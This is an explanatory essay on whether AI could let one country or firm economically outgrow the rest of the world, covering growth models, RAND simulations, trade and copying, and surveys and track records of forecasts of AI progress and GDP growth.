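The value of independence from foreign AI depends on the chance of a cut-off and the damage it would do. Suppose a $2 trillion economy has a 2 percent chance each year of losing foreign AI for a year, which would cost it 5 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. Complete protection is then worth about $2 billion a year. That might pay for secure data centres and a share in a fallback developer, but not for a leading developer that costs $40 billion a year, unless customers covered nearly all of the cost. If the economy relied on AI so heavily that the loss would cost half of GDP, the same protection would be worth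 $20 billion a year.

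## Models of one country growing away from the rest

The main trade models treat AI as a gradual gain in productivity. In these models, a country that buys its AI abroad can become much richer without catching up, because the leading country stays ahead by roughly the same proportion. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, a modest lead can become overwhelming, and the leading country may have reasons to stop selling its AI abroad.

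### How acceleration widens a lead

Suppose one country produces twice as much as another. If both grow by 3 percent a year, it will still produce twice as much in a hundred years. Now suppose that the two countries neither trade nor copy each other, and that each one's growth depends on its own output, Y:

dY/dt = k × Y^1.5

The growth rate is then k × √Y, so the larger country grows 1.41 times as fast at the start, and the difference increases from there. After t years, a country's output is its starting output divided by (1 − t/T)², where T is the number of years until its output becomes infinite in the model. If the smaller country starts by growing 3 percent a year, T is 67 years for it and 47 for the larger country.

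| Year | Follower's output | Leader's output | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3 to 1 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 15 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 87 | 14 to 1 |
| 45 | 9.5 | 970 | 102 to 1 |

After 40 years, the leader produces 14 times as much as the follower. That is 60 percent of the time the follower's output would take to become infinite on its own path. Five years later, the leader produces 99 percent of the two countries' combined output. The follower has grown richer too, and by then produces more than nine times as much as it did at the start.

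The leader needs extraordinary growth to reach 99 percent. By year 45, its output has risen 485-fold and is doubling every nine months. If a shortage of land or energy stopped its growth at 100 times the starting level, the lead would peak at about 26 to 1, and the follower could then catch up.

No economy has yet shown this kind of growth. The evidence of acceleration comes from AI development inside a few companies, while national productivity figures have barely moved.

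### Adding trade

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. He assumes that AI and robots eventually do both mental and physical work, so that growth keeps accelerating. Without trade, the largest economy gets further and further ahead of the others, as in the example.

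Countries that trade freely with one another grow more as a single large economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world, with the other three quarters, could outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow all the others.

Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce a little over 70 percent of world output. Britain is only one precedent, though, and its share later fell as other countries industrialised. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they would not need such a rise.

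But no country makes everything it needs. Chip factories, for example, cannot easily replace the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its former level. This would be a small sacrifice only if growth were already very fast. An economy that doubles every year would make up the loss in 19 months, but one that grows by 3 percent a year would need 37 years.

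The losses might also be unequal. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output. If its output fell to a fifth of its previous level while everyone else's fell to a third, its share would drop to 47 percent, and the others could outgrow it. Davidson finds it more plausible that the separation would be gradual, with the leader's output still rising but more slowly than with full trade.

A bloc would also have to stay together. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to join the bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a single country, whose government can prevent a breakaway, or a bloc united by an ideology.

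### Adding the spread of technology

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to invent each technology, while followers can start from a finished product. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on techniques from American companies. Buyers of AI services can train their own models on the answers they receive, and buyers of robots can take them apart.

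Copying helps a follower less the longer it takes. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be if a follower with an otherwise identical economy copied everything after a fixed delay.

| Time for output to double | Lead with a six-month delay | Lead with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1.01 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 months | 4 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| 1 month | 64 to 1 | 17 million to 1 |

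If followers copy the leader with a two-year delay, the leader produces 99 percent of total output only if output doubles at least every 3.6 months. If AI speeds up copying as much as invention, the delay shrinks too, and the lead stays modest. Copying is likely to speed up that much if followers can buy AI almost as good as the leader's, but unlikely to if the leader keeps its best AI to itself and people elsewhere have to work out how its products were made.

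Selling AI abroad would also move production abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI is worth more when combined with them. In Davidson's example, American AI shows German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. The robots then build more robots in Germany, so German output grows quickly.

German incomes might grow more slowly. If $70 of every $100 such a factory earned went to American owners, only $30 would stay in Germany before tax. Germany could tax the profits, and competition between AI companies could leave German manufacturers with more of the gains. Even so, a country could receive most of the world's income without producing most of the world's output.

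To prevent this spread, the leading country's government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Davidson expects this to require a large, coordinated effort that would make the country poorer in the short run and offend many of its citizens. Such an effort could happen if a small group seized power, or if a US-led bloc extended its chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson is unsure whether copying would keep the leading country below 90 percent of world output.

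### Adding resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the energy in the solar system would dominate economically. But Davidson points out that if countries claimed space in proportion to their output, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the new resources. Its share would rise towards 99 percent only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

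Claims in space could still make a temporary lead permanent. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and other countries could catch up. But if it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, they could not close the gap just by matching its technology. This argument assumes technology that nobody has and rivals who let the leader keep its claims.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else owns. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital nine times, to $512 trillion. That would take nine months if its capital doubled every month, but Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that rate it would take nine years, and rivals would probably have comparable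 AI long before then. Davidson later added that a rapid software intelligence explosion beforehand would make the scenario more plausible.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

Davidson's argument depends on the size of economies. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, presents a model that starts with a temporary head start in AI. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that keeps reinforcing itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance within any useful period. The model compares two blocs in three dimensions.

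| Dimension | What widens the gap | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how capable the AI is | AI that improves AI, and lessons from using it widely | Copying and the follower's own research |
| Deployment: how widely the economy uses AI | Better technology | Imitation, fewer new uses left for the leader, and hardware shortages |
| Hardware: how much computing capacity there is | Higher income, which pays for more hardware | The follower's investment and the spread of chip-making |

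When hardware is plentiful, the gaps between the two blocs can widen even if AI does not improve itself, because the technology and deployment leads add to each other. Suppose each lead would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own, but also adds some fraction of its size to the other lead every year. The blocs diverge if the product of those two fractions is greater than the product of the two rates of decline, which is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If both fractions are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the blocs converge, but if both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the blocs diverge.

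Scarce hardware first holds the leader back by limiting deployment. But the leader also uses its higher income to buy more hardware, which allows more deployment, and that improves its technology. Suppose that each year the technology and hardware leads each fade by 20 percent, and an income lead adds a tenth of its size to the hardware lead. The blocs then diverge if a deployment lead adds more than a fifth of its size to the technology lead each year.

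Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. About a fifth converged, while half produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. A longer head start widened the gaps but hardly changed how many simulations converged.

These shares depend heavily on one assumption, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma assumed that a technology lead could fade at up to 30 percent a year or reinforce itself at up to 50 percent a year, with every value in that range equally likely. The lead therefore reinforced itself from the start in about five eighths of the simulations. The approximate results for those simulations are very different from the results for the rest.

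| Outcome after 20 years | Technology lead feeds itself (about 2,500 runs) | Technology lead fades by itself (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold income gap | 78% | 5% |
| Divergence, but a smaller gap | 22% | 38% |
| Convergence | 0% | 56% |

The first group produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. These results depend on an acceleration that nobody has demonstrated across an economy. The 50 percent limit comes from assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology lead, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. The second group's results need no such acceleration, but they are much less dramatic. Across all the diverging simulations that fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

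The model also assumes that each feedback stays equally strong however large the gap becomes, which makes a runaway gap more likely. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead could settle at a large but finite size. The model has no explicit trade in goods and services and no alliances, so it leaves out several forces that Davidson considers important.

Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength restriction on the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains prevents a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases where the technology lead fades by itself, but in only 6 percent of those where the lead reinforces itself. Limiting where the leader can sell its AI prevents the gap in 15 percent and less than 1 percent of these cases, respectively. Acting earlier helps more, especially in the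 self-reinforcing cases. But a follower can restrict the leader's supplies only if it controls something the leader needs.

### Foreign investment and slow catch-up

Machines that replace labour could draw investment away from poorer countries, where cheap labour might otherwise attract factories and data centres and so spread the gains. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, find that better robots help rich countries more, because high wages have already led them to use more robots. Capital then moves from poor countries to rich ones.

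The 2020 version of the paper, by Alonso, Berg and colleagues, adds that GDP in the poorer country falls for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the fall may be permanent, because the goods those workers produce lose value relative to imports. This kind of divergence can happen even if growth does not accelerate.

Investment linked to AI already favours some countries over others. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) reports that China, India and South Korea, which produce digital goods as well as use them, attract more stable foreign investment. Many other emerging economies mainly import the technology and rely on money that investors can withdraw quickly. Political divisions could make this worse. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) finds that countries behind in AI are more exposed to restrictions on investment, because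 they depend more on foreign capital and technology to catch up.

Even with access to technology, countries can take decades to use it well. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) studied 1,097 five-year changes in countries' positions relative to the United States. Countries took an average of 16 years to leave the lowest group for capital per worker, but 44 years to leave the lowest group for productivity. Countries with below-median education and skills took 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above the median.

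These differences suggest that copying protects Germany from being left behind much better than it protects a poor country. They don't prove that education causes faster catch-up, since better-educated countries also tend to have better management and institutions. AI could speed up catch-up if it made foreign technology easier to adapt. Imam and Temple give the example of mobile phones in the Indian state of Kerala, which spread quickly among fishermen because they solved a specific problem, finding out which market to sell in.

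### The US government's view

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which the White House published in January, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. It discusses whether this could happen again. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) makes the same comparison as a warning. It reports that incomes barely differed between regions in 1800 but differed greatly by 1900. The Council's paper instead presents American dominance in AI as a goal.

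The Council of Economic Advisers mostly leaves out AI that can do everything people can, although it acknowledges that such AI would bring explosive growth. The other estimates it collects put the increase in GDP between about 1 and 45 percent, mostly over ten years. Even if the United States gained 45 percent and every other country gained nothing, the US share of world output would rise from 25 percent to only 33 percent, well short of the half that Davidson's argument requires.

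A lasting difference in growth rates could widen one country's lead further, even if its growth stopped accelerating. Suppose the US economy grew by 15 percent a year, about the rate at the end of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. The United States would pass half of world output after ten years but would need about 52 years to reach 99 percent, which would give other countries a long time to copy what it was doing.

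According to the Council's own data, the supply of AI is much more concentrated than its use. The United States had about 74 percent of AI computing capacity in May 2025, although the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, where the government also spends heavily. Yet the best model from Israel, which ranked last among the seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the best American one.

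Americans accounted for just 19 percent of ChatGPT traffic. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its models rises strongly with national income, and that use in Singapore was 4.6 times the level expected from its population. Existing differences in AI use are therefore a greater threat to the poorest countries than to America's closest competitors.

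The Council wants the United States to dominate partly by exporting its technology. The European Union, for example, has agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Such exports could bring in substantial income and make other countries dependent on American suppliers. But by Davidson's reasoning, they would also make it harder for the United States to outgrow its customers.

### Whether to sell, use or withhold AI

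A profit-seeking developer will sell AI abroad when it has enough chips and foreign customers will pay more than domestic ones. If chips are scarce, it may profit more by keeping the AI for its own use. If an hour on a chip would earn $5 from a foreign customer but add $8 to the value of the next model, using the chip for research is more profitable. Accelerating AI research could therefore reduce exports even without a government ban.

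Withholding AI makes sense when selling it would help a competitor so much that the developer would lose more than it earned from the sales. Suppose foreign sales bring in $20 billion in profit but help a rival catch up, which costs the developer $50 billion. If there is an 80 percent chance that the rival would catch up just as quickly using another supplier, withholding saves only $10 billion on average, so the developer should sell. It should withhold only if that chance is below 60 percent. Competition between several leading developers therefore keeps AI on sale, because a rival refused by one can buy from another.

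A government that cares about its country's relative position may refuse deals that would make both sides richer. Suppose the leader produces 600 and everyone else 400, and a deal would add 10 to the leader's output and 20 to the others'. The leader would be richer, but its share would fall from 60 to 59.2 percent. To keep its share, it needs at least 60 percent of the gains from each deal. If it produced 90 percent of world output, it would need 90 percent of the gains. The usual argument for free trade assumes that countries want to be richer, so it doesn't apply to a government that mainly wants to be further ahead.

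Other countries keep some bargaining power as long as the leader needs things it can't quickly replace. Suppose the leader's output would double every year with ASML's machines but stop growing without them, and that developing a substitute would take two years. If the leader refused ASML's terms, its output after those two years would be a quarter of what it could have been. The faster the leader could grow, the more it should be willing to pay to avoid a delay.

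That power lasts only until the leader finds a substitute, and AI might help it find one sooner. ASML would also have much more bargaining power if it could wait and sell to a second AI developer a few months behind the first. Countries that supply ordinary labour or common minerals have many competitors, so they would have little power over the leader unless they agreed to bargain together.

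## Forecasts and surveys

No economy yet grows fast enough to test the models of divergence, and estimates of how strongly AI speeds up its own development are still rough, so researchers have asked people for their best guesses. They ask AI specialists, economists, the public and often superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Most of these groups have recently underestimated how fast AI's abilities and revenue would grow, but their forecasts of GDP have hardly been tested.

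### The odds of a sharp acceleration

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The specialists' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better algorithms. To meet the survey's threshold, effective compute had to grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, so the pace of algorithmic progress would have to much more than triple. Suppose effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, fourfold from training compute and threefold from algorithms. Three years of that growth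 in one year would be a 1,728-fold increase. If training compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 432-fold in a year, about five and a half times the old pace.

Progress since then has been faster than the superforecasters' answer would suggest, but still below the threshold. By October 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Cotra calculated that the company's algorithmic efficiency was growing two to three times as fast. Both comparisons start from 2024 or later, when reasoning models had already sped up progress on three of the four measures that Epoch AI checked, so the increase over the 2018 to 2024 pace may be larger. However, the last two-year period that would count starts in January 2027, and progress over those two years would have to average three times the 2018 to 2024 pace.

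The two groups' forecasts would be close if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The specialists' median would be 20.5 percent, and the superforecasters' would rise to 18 percent. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach a working month of about 167 hours in nine or ten months. But those horizons are measured mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so even then AI might not outperform researchers on open-ended projects.

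In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. This is compatible with the pilot's 20 percent. AI that could first do this in late 2028 would come too late to triple the pace of progress over two years before 2029. It might also not speed up progress at all, if the difficulty of finding improvements rose quickly enough.

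### Forecasts of growth

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Almost all economists and institutions expect less than 3 percentage points, while AI insiders expect much more, in some cases 30. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts would be nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

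The lowest estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that automation would cut labour costs for those tasks by 27 percent. Labour is a little under 60 percent of total cost, so productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent over the decade.

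These inputs multiply, as they do in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, so doubling all three would raise the ten-year gain eightfold, to almost 6 percent. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. The 20 percent figure comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do, so Acemoglu's result is better read as an estimate for AI from around that time than as a forecast for AI that keeps improving.

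At the other end, Epoch AI's GATE model produces growth of 30 percent a year by 2035 under its default settings. But its lead author, Ege Erdil, told Cunningham's readers not to take this as a personal forecast, because Erdil expects such growth to take longer. Collections like this one mix personal forecasts with model results.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of US growth that economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were policy researchers and staff at AI companies. All four groups also forecast growth under a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The table gives median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years before each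 date.

| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | To 2030, rapid AI | To 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Most official and private forecasts put growth in the late 2020s at around 2 percent, so 2.5 percent is mildly optimistic. Even the 5.3 percent that AI experts expect if AI advances rapidly has a near precedent. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), broadband internet helped raise US growth to around 5 percent in the late 1990s.

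The survey casts doubt on a sharp divide between insiders and economists. The typical AI expert expected the same growth up to 2030 as the typical economist, although some expected more than 10 percent a year if AI progressed rapidly. Cunningham's collection may exaggerate the divide because it includes only insiders who published a forecast, and someone at an AI company who expects 2.5 percent growth has little reason to write an essay about it.

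But the survey by Karger and colleagues has a selection problem too. They contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference, but such adjustments can't correct for how interested people were in AI.

The groups expect faster AI progress to favour owners. In the rapid scenario, economists expect workers' share of income to fall from 55 percent to 45 percent by 2050, and AI experts expect it to fall to 40 percent. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent. The public is more likely than economists to support government remedies. A guaranteed government-funded job for anyone who wants one would have the support of 57 percent of the public but only 14 percent of economists, while 48 percent of the public and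 37 percent of economists support a universal basic income of $1,000 a month.

### Why the two sides do not converge

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts shared their arguments. Participants could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand the other side. They estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median probability fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent during the tournament, while the experts' stayed at 25 percent.

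In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their views still did not converge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they had disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Because the participants were not debating growth, the study is weaker evidence about it than the essay implies.

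In the essay, a sceptic about explosive growth writes that neither side's arguments are strong enough to overcome people's starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI. Growth models, for example, can produce either ordinary or explosive growth, depending on assumptions that the other side does not share.

Probability theory helps explain this. Suppose both groups see evidence that is four times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Someone who started at 2.5 percent should move to 9 percent, and someone who started at 25 percent should move to 57 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before. To reach 50 percent, the first person would need evidence that is 39 times as likely, rather than four times.

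Researchers also disagree about why the forecasts differ. Cunningham concluded that the disagreement is mostly about how capable AI will become, which fits Acemoglu's reliance on a 2023 estimate of what AI can do. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their respondents. When they asked economists to assume rapid AI progress, the forecasts for growth to 2030 spread further apart. The middle 80 percent of the combined forecasts ran from 1.2 to 6.4 percent a year, compared with 0.7 to 4.6 percent without that assumption. The economists' most common reason for expecting little growth was that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread.

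METR's pilot found a similar disagreement when it asked how likely extreme events were, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI did not close the gap. The specialists mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split, so the groups may not have been imagining the same AI. The economists may also have interpreted the rapid scenario differently from one another, but its description is detailed, so misreadings probably don't explain all of the spread in their answers.

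The way people think about growth rates may add to the gap. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from that. Twice as rich means 4.7 percent a year, and ten times as rich means 16.6 percent. They suspect that many people who find 15 percent growth plausible would find a tenfold increase in income implausible. They explain high forecasts mainly by people in the AI industry extrapolating from what they see around them; an engineer at a company where code output has risen 45-fold sees very little of the work of builders or nurses.

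### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen within six months, six to eighteen months was a good guess.

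| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
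| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

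These misses are correlated. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, expected it to fall back partway towards the older trend. It stayed on the faster trend, so many of the forecasts were too low. The misses over the 18 months are therefore closer to one big surprise than to many separate errors, and they don't show that forecasters will be too cautious next time.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI found that one survey's median forecast for RE-Bench, a test of open-ended machine learning problems, was 1.1, very close to the actual score of 1.13. The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, was too high, at 88 percent against an actual 80.9 percent.

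Some well-known forecasts were too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. According to Todd, it predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

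Forecast dates for milestones change especially easily. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed back the group's median date for full automation of coding by three to five years. Most of the change came from improvements to the model rather than new evidence about AI.

How accurate company leaders appear also depends on the scoring rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions and counts four of the five settled ones as misses, though five predictions chosen for their boldness are too few to judge anyone by. One of the misses is Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. At Anthropic itself, the share passed 90 percent only in 2026. That delay makes the forecast a failure under a strict count, but it is roughly right under Todd's looser rule.

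### Interests and untested forecasts

Company leaders have a financial reason to predict rapid progress, because investors pay for expected growth. Clark and Amodei both work for a company that has filed to sell shares to the public. This interest has not made their capability forecasts less accurate than those of outsiders, but the same may not be true of revenue forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, though outsiders' forecasts of industry revenue had mostly been too low.

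Selection bias affects forecasts even when nobody has money at stake. People who specialise in forecasting AI have often chosen the field because they expect AI to matter a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this point about Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users seem unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters are less prone to this bias, but they know less about AI. Some of their 2022 predictions about training compute had proved wrong by the time 80,000 Hours reviewed them.

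Forecasters who were right about AI capability may still be wrong about GDP. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Optimists and sceptics mostly agreed on this, so the outcome favours neither side. The revenue surprise is also weak evidence about GDP, because $100 billion a year is only about 0.3 percent of US output, and some of that revenue comes from other countries.

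Growth over the next few years may be weak evidence of AI's effect on the economy unless it is extreme. Average growth of 3.5 percent up to 2030 would be one percentage point above the median forecast, but still within the range that economists considered plausible without assuming rapid AI.

AI use at work should provide an earlier test. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, or 24 percent if AI progresses rapidly, up from about 3 percent in 2024. If Todd's figure of 5.7 percent for the end of 2025 measures the same thing, use is on course to pass 10 percent well before 2030. That would be evidence against the slow adoption the economists expected, but not against their view that adoption takes a long time to raise output.

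Double-digit growth would be much easier to recognise. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.
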